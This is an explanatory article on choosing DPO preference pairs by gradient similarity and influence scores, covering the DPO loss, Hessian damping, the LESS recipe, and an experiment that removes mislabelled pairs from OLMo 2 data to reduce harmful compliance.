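# Choosing preference pairs by gradient and influence scores

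## How a preference pair's effect on a target is estimated

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually one of the last, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) has judged better. The better response is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected", as in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025).

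Some preference pairs have unreliable labels, because annotators make mistakes or the two responses are about equally good. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of the preference data used to align language models is noisy. Even a correctly labeled pair may not serve the developer's goal. For example, a pair that compares two poems does little to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Some methods therefore estimate each pair's effect on a stated target and use that score to decide whether to keep, drop or relabel the pair. Most of these scores are computed from gradients of the training loss or from influence functions, an older statistical tool.

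### The DPO loss

The older way of training on preference pairs is to first fit a reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to a number. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one is σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference in rewards into a probability.

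Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalized problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies a response's old probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the difference between their rewards. What remains is the margin, which requires nothing but log-probabilities from two models:

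m = β × [(log-probability gain of the chosen response) − (log-probability gain of the rejected response)]

Each gain is relative to the reference model, a frozen copy that is ordinarily the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss of a single pair is

loss(pair) = −log σ(m)

and training lowers the average of this over all pairs. Values of β usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5, according to Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. To get a feel for the scale, take β = 0.1 and suppose that training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lowered the rejected one's by 20. The margin is then 3 and the loss about 0.05. At the start, with both gains at zero, the loss was log 2, or about 0.69.

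The gradient of a loss is the vector of its slopes with respect to every parameter of the model, and a training step moves the parameters a little way against it. For the DPO loss of one pair the chain rule gives the gradient quickly. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The gradient of m itself is β times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's, since the reference model is constant and drops out. Multiplying them:

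∇loss(pair) = −β × (1 − σ(m)) × d

where d, the difference vector, is the chosen gradient minus the rejected gradient. It is the direction in parameter space in which the chosen response gains fastest on the rejected one. The factor β(1 − σ(m)) is a positive number, the pair's weight, and it determines how hard a training step pushes along d. The weight is close to β when the model has the pair badly the wrong way round and close to zero when the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matters: without the weight, training could make the language model degenerate.

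### The ideal measurement

Suppose a developer has N training pairs and wants to lower the loss on a target set of held-out pairs or other examples. The obvious measure of one pair's value is its leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in target loss between a model trained on all N pairs and one trained from the same starting point on the other N − 1. The pair helped if the loss is higher without it.

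Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that computing exact leave-one-out effects for a dataset of N pairs takes N + 1 training runs. Their own analysis used only 5,000 training pairs, but at one hour per run, this would still take 5,001 hours, or close to seven months, on a single machine. The results would probably also be noisy, because removing one pair in 5,000 barely changes the target loss, and reshuffling the data also changes it slightly. Leave-one-out training is therefore impractical for sorting a preference dataset, but it is useful as a definition of a pair's effect and, on very small models, as a check on estimates that need less compute.

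### One step of training

A more modest question needs no retraining: if the model took one more step on this pair, now, what would happen to the target loss? Write θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate. A step of plain gradient descent on the pair gives

new θ = θ − η × ∇loss(pair)

For a small step, the change in the target loss is approximately its own gradient dotted with the change in the parameters (the first-order term of a Taylor expansion):

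change in target loss ≈ −η × ∇target loss · ∇loss(pair)

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. When it is positive the step lowers the target loss, and when it is negative the step raises it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, sets out for training examples in general. The learning rate is the same for every pair and has no bearing on the ranking, so the simplest influence score leaves it out:

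score(pair) = ∇target loss · ∇loss(pair)

The target loss is an average over the target set, and its gradient is therefore the mean of the gradients of the target examples. One can compute that mean once and reuse it for every candidate. If the target examples are preference pairs too, the DPO gradient goes in on both sides and the minus signs cancel. Zhang and colleagues arrive at

score(pair) = β(1 − σ(m)) × (d · t)

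where t is the target direction: the mean, over the target pairs, of each one's weight times its difference vector. A pair scores high when the change that favours its chosen response over its rejected one is also the change that favours the chosen responses in the target set.

Target pairs have their own weights, and those on which the model already has a large margin contribute almost nothing, so t mostly reflects the target pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right. If half of the target set pulls in one direction and half in the opposite one, the two halves cancel because t is a mean. Every candidate then scores near zero, including candidates that would be very good for one of the halves.

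A lower target loss does not necessarily mean that the model writes better answers. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall because the chosen response becomes more probable or because the rejected one becomes less probable. Feng and colleagues differentiated the loss with respect to the two responses' probability ratios and found that, once training has moved the ratios apart, the slope is steeper for the rejected response's ratio. A pair may therefore score highly mainly because it makes the rejected responses in the target set less probable.

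The one-step argument is older than preference optimization. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it to trace a prediction back to the training data. Their method, TracIn, tracks how the loss on a test point changes each time training uses a given example, and the practical version adds up gradient dot products at a few saved checkpoints. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of such methods, objects that the theory unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time. This objection applies fully to language models. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, for instance, trained in batches of 124 with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps, so their model's actual steps differed from the one in the formula. A dot product of raw gradients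 may still rank pairs usefully, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested.

### What the other pairs do: the Hessian

An estimate based on one training step also leaves out the rest of training. In a full run, the changes a pair makes to the model alter later updates from the other data, and some of the pair's effects persist while others vanish. Influence functions are an attempt to account for this. The derivation used in machine learning comes from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which took it from robust statistics.

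They start from a model that has finished training, so that its parameters minimize the average loss over n examples and the gradient of that average is zero. Now give one example a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves, and at the new minimum the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of the example's loss must again be zero. Expand this condition around the old parameters and keep only terms of first order in ε:

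0 ≈ H × (shift in θ) + ε × ∇loss(example)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which records how the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift gives −ε × H⁻¹ ∇loss(example), and the chain rule turns a shift in parameters into a change in the target loss. Removing an example amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Without it, then, the target loss is higher by about 1/n times

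score(pair) = ∇target loss · H⁻¹ ∇loss(pair)

Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian in this general influence formula as a measure of how much the other training points resist a change in the parameters. A single example shifts the parameters very little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, but can shift them a lot in directions where the loss is flat.

Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang define influence as the change in test loss from giving an example more weight, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula and makes helpful examples negative. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias do the same, so they delete the examples with the most positive values. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so that an example is positive if the model would lose confidence without it. Zhang and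 colleagues use the positive form in their main text and the negative form in an appendix derivation. From here on, a positive score marks a helpful pair, whatever the source's convention.

Replacing H with the identity matrix reduces the general formula to the dot product from the one-step argument. Zhang and colleagues justify this replacement by assuming that the loss landscape is "locally isotropic", meaning that it curves equally in all directions. Any multiple of the identity would also work, since it rescales all scores equally. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias call the dot product gradient similarity and use it as a baseline against the full formula. Gradient similarity needs no assumption about curvature to estimate the effect of the next small step, but it needs isotropy to estimate the leave-one-out effect.

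Isotropy seems unlikely for preference data. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes DPO with a linear approximation around its starting point, in which a pair's margin is β times the dot product of its difference vector with the change in the parameters. Under this approximation, DPO is a logistic regression on difference vectors, and its Hessian is an average of terms, one for each training pair, each built from the outer product of that pair's difference vector with itself. The Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity only if the difference vectors spread evenly over every direction in parameter space. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer or more polite, for example, many difference vectors will share a large component, and the loss will curve much more along that component than in directions orthogonal to it.

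An approximate Hessian that sums 5,000 such terms can have curvature in at most 5,000 directions, while a language model has millions or billions of parameters. The matrix is therefore flat in most directions and has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity to H before inverting. Koh and Liang do so when the Hessian has negative curvature, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias set λ to 0.01. As λ grows, the identity term dominates H and the damped score tends toward gradient similarity, so the choice of λ determines where a reported influence score falls between the two kinds of score.

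The evidence that curvature matters, and that the formula can work, comes from far smaller models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens and computed influences on a test image of a seven, with and without the Hessian. Without it, every training image of a seven came out as helpful and every image of a one as harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative dot product and only the label decides the sign. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images were sevens that were very unlike the test image by the model's measure.

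"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also checked the formula against leave-one-out retraining. Predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a logistic regression on ten digits. For a 2,616-parameter convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 with damping. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum. A language model partway through DPO meets neither condition, so the digit results are encouraging but limited evidence about preference pairs.

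### Which weights, and when

These calculations are difficult mainly because of their size. For a model with a billion parameters, each pair's gradient has a billion numbers and the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Most researchers avoid the full parameter space by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's experiment on a Llama model of about a billion parameters, the LoRA weights made up 0.12 percent of the total, or around 1.2 million numbers. (Their model was a reward model trained on pairs of summaries, not a DPO model, but its loss has the same logistic form.) Gradients of that size are manageable, but the Hessian would still have more than a trillion entries, so one has to approximate its product with a vector instead of writing it out. Scores computed this way measure only effects that pass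 through the LoRA weights, which matters little if the final training also uses LoRA.

The moment of scoring matters more and is easier to overlook. Gradients and margins both depend on the current parameters. Before any preference training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2, regardless of how hard the pair is or whether its label is obvious or absurd. This weight appears in the analysis by Cai and colleagues, where the first update is β/2 times the average difference vector. At that point, pairs differ only in the length and direction of their difference vectors.

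For this reason many methods begin with a warm-up, a short training run before scoring. Zhang and colleagues suggest one epoch, a single pass through the training set. After the warm-up, the margins have spread out and the weights are informative. Pairs that the model has already learned get small scores, because 1 − σ(m) is close to zero for them. Under SLiC, an alternative to DPO that uses a hinge loss, the drop is abrupt. Zhang and colleagues show that the score is exactly zero once the margin exceeds 1. A score near zero is therefore ambiguous. The pair may be unrelated to the target, with a difference vector at right angles to t, or its difference vector may point in the same direction as t but the model has already learned the pair. Discarding low-scoring pairs after a long warm-up removes both kinds.

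TracIn partly avoids this problem by summing over checkpoints, which counts a pair's early steps even if its weight has since faded. However, each checkpoint requires another round of gradients.

### Swapping the labels

If a pair has a strongly negative score, an alternative to deleting it is to suppose that the annotator got it backwards and exchange the two responses. Koh and Liang note that their approximation covers changes of label: the estimated effect is the influence of the altered example minus that of the original. For DPO one can work this out exactly. Exchanging the responses reverses the difference vector and also reverses the margin, so the weight changes from β(1 − σ(m)) to βσ(m). The new score is

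score(swapped pair) = −e^m × score(pair)

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score and multiplies the score's size by e^m, where m is the margin before the swap. At zero margin e^m is 1, so only the sign changes. At margin 3, a helpful pair becomes about twenty times as harmful as it was helpful, because the model now ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and the pair's weight rises sharply.

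The same calculation can help find mislabelled pairs. If the warm-up has taught the model the general pattern, a pair that contradicts it will have a negative margin and a large weight. If the pair's gradient also points away from the target's, its score will be conspicuously bad. This stops working if the warm-up runs long enough for the model to memorize the wrong label, because the margin then turns positive and the pair's score becomes small.

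Relabelling a pair changes its score by −β × (d · t), the swapped score minus the original. This change does not depend on the margin, so two pairs with the same difference vector would gain equally from a swap however well the model has learned them, even though their scores may be very different. Ranking by the ordinary score is therefore not quite right for choosing which pairs to relabel rather than delete.

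### An example with two parameters

As an example, suppose a model has only two parameters and β = 0.1. The target set is one pair with difference vector (1, 0) and a margin of zero, so its weight is 0.05 and t = (0.05, 0). Of three candidate pairs, A has a difference vector that points mostly in the target's direction, with some component in the other parameter. B's vector is the longest and points exactly in the target's direction, but the model has already learned that pair. C's vector points partly away from the target.

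| Pair | Difference vector | Margin | Weight | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.89 | −0.005 |
| B | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.0047 | 0.00095 | 1.00 | −0.019 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.0025 | −0.45 | 0.0025 |

Pair A's score is 0.05 × (2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0) = 0.005. For pair B, 1 − σ(3) is about 0.047, so the weight is about 0.0047 and the score is about 0.0047 × 4 × 0.05, or 0.00095. Pair C's score is 0.05 × (−1 × 0.05) = −0.0025.

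The cosine column divides each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so its values depend only on the angle between them. Many methods rank by cosine. *GradAlign* (2026), for instance, selects training problems for reinforcement learning by the cosine between each problem's gradient and the mean gradient over a validation set. Here the best pair is A by dot product, by a factor of five, but B by cosine.

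For DPO, the disagreement comes from the pair's weight, which multiplies the whole gradient and so cancels when the gradient is divided by its length. Pair B has a cosine of 1.00 at margin 3, and would have the same cosine at margin 0 or 30 if its difference vector stayed the same. Cosine therefore doesn't measure how much the model can still learn from a pair. If B is added to the training set, the DPO loss will still give it a small weight, so it will hardly change the model.

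Still, there is a case for cosine, because the length of a difference vector is not a reliable signal of value. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too, and a long response can have a large gradient just because it is long. A ranking by dot product may then fill up with long responses. If the scoring model has had a warm-up that the final model will not repeat, some would also count it as an advantage that cosine ignores the margin, since the final model still has to learn what the scoring model has already learned. When training restarts from the beginning, B's margin returns to zero and its dot product rises to 0.01, twice that of A. Neither measure is right in general. The dot product estimates the effect of a step from the current parameters, while cosine is more stable but can't be interpreted that way.

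Curvature can change the ranking in the table again. Suppose the rest of the training data links the two parameters, so that the loss curves gently (0.2) when they rise together and steeply (1.8) when they move apart. The corresponding Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 off it. Using its inverse in the general formula changes the scores to about 0.019 for A, 0.0026 for B and 0.0042 for C. Pair C, which was harmful, is now helpful and ranks above B. It initially lowers the first parameter and raises the second, but moving them apart steeply increases the loss on the other pairs, so both have risen by the time training settles. This matrix is invented for illustration. The links in real preference data might be this strong or almost absent, and a dot product does not measure them.

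These figures each describe a change to a single pair, but selection changes thousands of pairs at once, and the single-pair estimates do not simply add up. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, observe that removing a group can move the optimal parameters far enough to make the first-order approximation loose, and they propose a second-order correction. For example, two near-duplicate preference pairs that both move the model toward the target will both score high, but training on one raises the other's margin and lowers its weight. The combined effect of the highest-scoring pairs can therefore be much smaller than the sum of their scores.

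Researchers who accept these calculations still disagree about how to use them to choose pairs. One approach follows *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting instruction-tuning examples, and favours pairs whose gradients align most closely with the target. Another keeps the Hessian and uses influence functions mainly to find and remove bad pairs. Zhang and colleagues distrust the highest-ranked pairs as much as the lowest-ranked ones and keep those in the middle, using a rule they call the truncated influence function. Others consider gradients unnecessary because margins and differences in loss come close enough and require only forward passes through a model. Across all four approaches, researchers also dispute the evidence on whether scored pairs beat the same number of random pairs, whether scoring is worth its compute, and whether pairs selected with one model suit another.

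## The case for choosing pairs whose gradients point toward the target

The one-step argument leads directly to a rule for choosing data, which is to rank every candidate pair by how much a training step on it would lower the target loss and keep the highest-ranked pairs. The rule is appealing partly because the developer only has to supply target examples and doesn't have to define a good pair in advance. Mislabelled and irrelevant pairs should both rank too low to be kept, without anyone having to look for them.

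The usual starting point is *LESS*, which applies the rule to instruction tuning, the stage before preference optimization in which a model learns to imitate one given response to each prompt. *LESS* argues that developers should select data for its effect on the target loss, even if the data looks nothing like the target. In one comparison, the target was a single question-answering example in Bengali. A word-frequency method and one that compares a model's hidden states both selected Bengali text from other tasks, such as hate-speech detection. *LESS* selected an English example of the same kind of task, answering a question from a given passage.

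### The LESS recipe

LESS starts from TracIn's sum of gradient dot products over checkpoints, with each checkpoint weighted by its learning rate. Choosing data this way is circular because, after the first epoch, the model's parameters depend on the data that the scores are supposed to select. LESS gets around this with a warm-up run that trains on a random 5 percent of the candidates for four epochs. It saves the model after each epoch and uses these four checkpoints in place of those from the final training run. The warm-up uses LoRA, which reduces each gradient to less than 2 percent of its full size for a model with 7 billion parameters.

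The next change concerns the optimizer. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients (the momentum) and one of past squared gradients. The step for an example is roughly

Γ(example) = momentum updated with ∇loss(example) / √(squared average updated with ∇loss(example)²)

and the dot product becomes ∇target loss · Γ(example). Only the training side changes, because the target gradient is there as the slope of the target loss and nobody takes a step along it. The running averages also come from the warm-up, which is a second reason to have one.

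Even with LoRA, a gradient may have around a hundred million entries, and LESS needs four gradients for every candidate. It therefore multiplies each one by a fixed random matrix of +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. Such random projections approximately preserve dot products (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). For two unrelated gradients, the error in the cosine is typically about 0.01, or one over the square root of 8,192. The stored gradients of about 270,000 examples took up only 17.7 gigabytes in *LESS*, and they can be reused for a new target, so one only has to compute the new target's own gradients.

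LESS then replaces the dot product with the cosine. The instruction-tuning loss is an average over the tokens of a response, and longer responses turn out to have smaller gradients. Raw dot products therefore favour short examples, and selecting by them gave markedly worse models. The full score is

score(example) = sum over checkpoints of [learning rate × cos(mean target gradient, Γ(example))]

If the target consists of several subtasks, LESS computes a mean gradient for each subtask and gives every example its highest score on any of them. This prevents gradients from different subtasks from cancelling each other in a single mean. LESS then trains the model on the 5 percent of examples with the highest scores.

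### How well it works for instruction tuning

*LESS* reports results on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), question answering in nine languages (TyDiQA) and hard reasoning problems (BBH). For Llama-2-7B, averaged over three random seeds for the two subsets, they were:

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
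| All data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The standard deviations across seeds for this model were between 0.4 and 0.7 points, so the advantage over random data is fairly clear. It is less uniform than the paper's text suggests, ranging from 0.6 to 3.7 points in the results for three models, compared with the stated 2 to 5 points across all models and tasks. The selected 5 percent beat the whole dataset in five of nine combinations of model and task. Selections made with a smaller model also beat random ones.

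LESS loses most of its benefit without the warm-up. Averaged over the three tasks, random data scored 46.0, LESS without a warm-up 46.2, and LESS with its usual warm-up 49.3. Warming up on all of the candidates raised the score to 50.5, while using one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8. Without a warm-up there are no Adam averages, so that version used plain gradients, and its comparison with standard LESS therefore reflects two changes.

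In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind the recipe more directly. They sorted candidates into ten bands by distance from the target, trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band, and measured the loss on the target examples. When distance was measured with LESS gradients, the loss rose steadily with distance. With hidden states or sentence embeddings, the relation was weak or inconsistent, and sometimes training on the farthest band gave the lowest loss. These results are good support for the core claim that gradient similarity predicts the effect on the target loss.

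Lower target loss did not reliably lead to better task performance. In the closest band, models trained on examples chosen by sentence embeddings outperformed those trained on LESS examples on four of five tasks, even though their target loss was much higher. When Nayak and colleagues switched to another pool of candidates, LESS distances still tracked the target loss, but selections based on hidden states and embeddings matched or beat LESS on the tasks. Random subsets also caught up with many selection methods as the subsets grew.

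Their experiments also test the LESS gradients with other ways of picking examples. They scored each candidate by its highest similarity to any single target example, rather than its similarity to subtask means, and selected the top scorers. This consistently underperformed on three of the five tasks. For small subsets, it worked better to cycle through the target examples, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each. This prevents a few target examples with many close matches from filling the whole subset, which can happen when candidates are ranked by their best match.

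### What changes for preference pairs

Applying LESS to DPO means replacing the instruction-tuning gradient with the gradient of the DPO loss, which requires running the model on both responses in a pair. The target examples also become preference pairs, which give the developer more control than a set of example answers would, because each pair specifies both what the model should move toward and what it should move away from.

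The length bias that led LESS to use the cosine also reverses under DPO, where long responses tend to have large gradients. Cosine removes the bias in either direction.

Adam also affects how LESS scores pairs the model has already learned. With plain DPO gradients, the cosine ignores how well the model has learned a pair. LESS, however, computes Γ from both the pair's gradient and the momentum from the warm-up. With Adam's usual settings, the updated average is nine tenths old momentum and one tenth new gradient. If the model has already learned a pair, the new gradient is close to zero, so Γ consists almost entirely of old momentum. All such pairs therefore get nearly the same score, which depends on how well the last steps of the warm-up lined up with the target. If they lined up well, a large group of already learned pairs could rank quite high. A short warm-up limits this, since fewer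 pairs will have reached a large margin.

### Removing pairs from the OLMo 2 data

The most informative test of LESS on preference data is an experiment with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, chose this model because its developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can change some of the preference pairs, rerun DPO from the same starting model, and see the effect.

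The DPO dataset has 378,341 pairs. To build it, the developers collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and a random other response became the rejected one. Nobody intended to teach the model to comply with harmful requests, but after DPO it sometimes did so when a prompt also contained a harmless extra instruction. Before DPO, it almost never did. Xiao and Aranguri found that some pairs for such requests were mislabeled, with a compliant response as the chosen one and a refusal as the rejected one.

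The evaluation used GPT-5-mini to judge 100 responses to each of 120 prompts for the behaviour. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 90.6 percent of a 500-response sample. The model trained on the unmodified data gave a harmful response 7.63 percent of the time.

Their version of LESS follows the original closely. It uses a LoRA warm-up of four epochs on a random 5 percent of the pairs, Adam-adjusted gradients of the DPO loss at several checkpoints, and a projection to 8,192 dimensions. The target set consists of 150 pairs in which the harmful response is marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected, so it represents the behaviour the developer wants to get rid of. A positive score means that a pair helps teach this behaviour, and the highest-ranked pairs are the ones to remove.

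Xiao and Aranguri proposed another method, the probing vector, which uses activations (the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads text) instead of gradients. For each of the same 150 prompts, they fed a harmful and a harmless response through the starting model, averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each response, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The probing vector is the mean of the 150 differences. They computed a vector for each preference pair in the same way, subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen response's, and scored the pair by the cosine between its vector and the probing vector. To check that the probing vector captures the behaviour, they added it to the starting model's activations at twice its normal strength, and the harmful rate on prompts with an extra instruction rose from zero to 29 percent. Scoring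 the dataset this way took about a tenth of the compute that LESS needed.

A third ranking came from a language model that rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair and sorted the pairs by the difference. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top pairs or swapped their labels, then retrained. The table gives the harmful response rates in percent.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
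|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Using LESS to remove just 3,000 pairs, or 0.8 percent of the dataset, halved the harmful rate. Removing 12,000 cut it by almost 60 percent. The probing vector lowered the rate more slowly at first but had the lowest rate after 30,000 removals, which Xiao and Aranguri report as 63 percent below the baseline.

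How far we can trust the smaller differences depends on how much the rate varies between training runs. Xiao and Aranguri computed their 95 percent intervals, which are between 0.2 and 0.5 points either way, by resampling the test prompts with the trained model held fixed, so the intervals don't include this variation. They are also about as narrow as they would be if all 12,000 responses were independent, so they may be too narrow even for the variation between prompts.

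The random removals give some idea of the missing variation. Removing a few percent of the pairs at random should hardly change the model's behaviour, and removing 12,000 should not do more harm than removing 3,000 or 30,000. Yet the three rates are 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67, a spread of 1.5 points. Treating these three models and the baseline as four runs of the same experiment gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 1 point by chance alone. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate, but this one is more realistic than the published intervals.

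By this standard, LESS clearly beats random removal at 3,000 and 12,000 pairs, by 3.0 and 5.1 points. At 30,000 the gap is 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. LESS and the probing vector are indistinguishable at 12,000, and LESS's 1.4-point lead at 3,000 is not conclusive either.

### Why LESS might weaken at 30,000 pairs

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the problem is the kind of information a gradient contains. A gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a data point locally, and they think this becomes noisy further down the ranking, where the pairs are less similar to the target. They think activation differences reflect what a pair means, which stays stable over a much longer list. They did not test this hypothesis. The random projection is a definite source of noise, since it alone can put two pairs in the wrong order if their cosines differ by less than 0.01.

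Still, noise doesn't quite explain the numbers. The 30,000 pairs include the 12,000 whose removal had brought the rate down to 3.10. If the other 18,000 were no better than a random selection, removing them too should have left the rate at around 3, but it rose to 5.78. For that rise to be a real effect, the other 18,000 would have to include many pairs that teach the model to refuse.

The label swaps make this explanation doubtful. Swapping a pair that teaches refusal makes it teach compliance, so it should do more damage than removing the pair. But swapping 30,000 pairs chosen by LESS gave a rate of 2.51, almost the same as swapping 12,000. The model with 30,000 removals may instead have come from an unlucky training run. A rise of 2.7 points would be large for chance if the standard deviation is really 0.7, though, so neither explanation is entirely convincing. Two or three more training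 runs with the 30,000 removals would probably settle the question.

The evidence that activation scores are more stable is also mixed. When Xiao and Aranguri scored each pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 individual vectors, instead of its cosine with their mean, removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave 4.98, 5.86 and 4.52 percent. This small change in the activation method removed the steady improvement.

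### Swapped labels and side effects

Swapping the labels of the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the probing vector cut the harmful rate by 78 percent, the largest reduction for any list of individual pairs. Part of this reduction didn't depend on which pairs were chosen, since swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96 percent.

A likely reason is that reversing thousands of correct labels weakens DPO as a whole, leaving the model closer to the one it started from, which nearly always refused. Two of the three capability tests fit this explanation. DPO on the original data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.8 to 72.5, but after 30,000 random swaps the score was 68.5. DPO also reduced needless refusals of safe requests, measured by XSTest, from 14.4 to 6.8 percent, but after the random swaps the rate was 10.8 percent. The third test, IFEval,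 which measures how well a model follows instructions, does not fit, because its score went up.

A swap should therefore be compared with a random swap of the same size. LESS beats the random swap by about 2.5 points at both 12,000 and 30,000 swaps. The probing vector beats it by 3.3 points at 30,000 but trails it by 1.2 at 12,000, where its rate was 6.33. At 30,000 swaps, GSM8K scores fell by 3 to 4.5 points under all four rankings, so inverting that many pairs lowers the score however they are chosen.

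Removing pairs had smaller side effects, with GSM8K and IFEval staying within about 2 points of the baseline in every condition. Needless refusals rose from 6.8 to 10.8 percent after removing 3,000 pairs with LESS, compared with 8.0 percent after random removal. The standard errors are close to 2 points, so this may be due to chance, but it is an expected side effect because some of the pairs that favour compliance with a doubtful request also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests.

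Xiao and Aranguri also used the rankings to find which of the 20 source models had contributed most to the problem. For each ranking, they took the four models whose chosen responses were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs, removed every pair with a response from any of them, and retrained. The harmful rate fell to 3.28 percent with LESS and to 1.17 percent, the lowest in the experiment, with the variant of the activation method that uses the highest of 150 cosines. They did not remove four source models at random for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to good attribution and how much to losing a large part of the data.

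This evidence covers one behaviour in one family of models, and the cause was a set of reversed labels that any reader would recognize. This favours a gradient method because the harmful pairs and the target pairs push the model in nearly the same direction. LESS may not be as good at finding the pairs that make a model slightly more helpful.

### Pairs that raise an evaluation score

So far, the target has been a loss, but a lower loss does not guarantee better responses. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) target the evaluation score itself. They study how to choose preference pairs for training a model to write like a particular user. No such pairs exist at the start, only one text by the user for each prompt, so the developer has to make them by sampling several responses from the model and picking two.

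Let q be the score that a response gets from some fixed evaluation, with higher being better, and let the objective be the model's average score over its own responses. The derivation compares the gradient of this objective with the direction of a DPO step. Write g for the gradient of a response's log-probability, with subscripts c and r for the chosen and rejected responses. From two sampled responses, one can estimate the gradient of the objective as proportional to

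q_c × g_c + q_r × g_r

as long as the model has not moved far from the one that generated them. (Otherwise each term needs a correction for the change in the response's probability.) A DPO step moves the parameters along β(1 − σ(m)) × (g_c − g_r). The dot product of the two estimates how much the step raises the average score:

β(1 − σ(m)) × [q_c(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r) − q_r(|g_r|² − g_c · g_r)]

Computing this for every possible pair would require the gradient of every response. Jin and colleagues avoid that with two assumptions, namely that the gradients of different responses are nearly orthogonal and that they all have about the same length. The expression then reduces, up to a constant, to

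score(pair) = (1 − σ(m)) × (q_c − q_r)

For each prompt, the method generates ten responses, computes this score for every pair, and trains with ordinary DPO on the best pair. The selection rule is derived from an argument about aligning gradients, but it does not use gradients itself. At the start of training, all margins are zero, so the rule picks the responses with the highest and lowest evaluation scores. Later, with margins from a partly trained model, it gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

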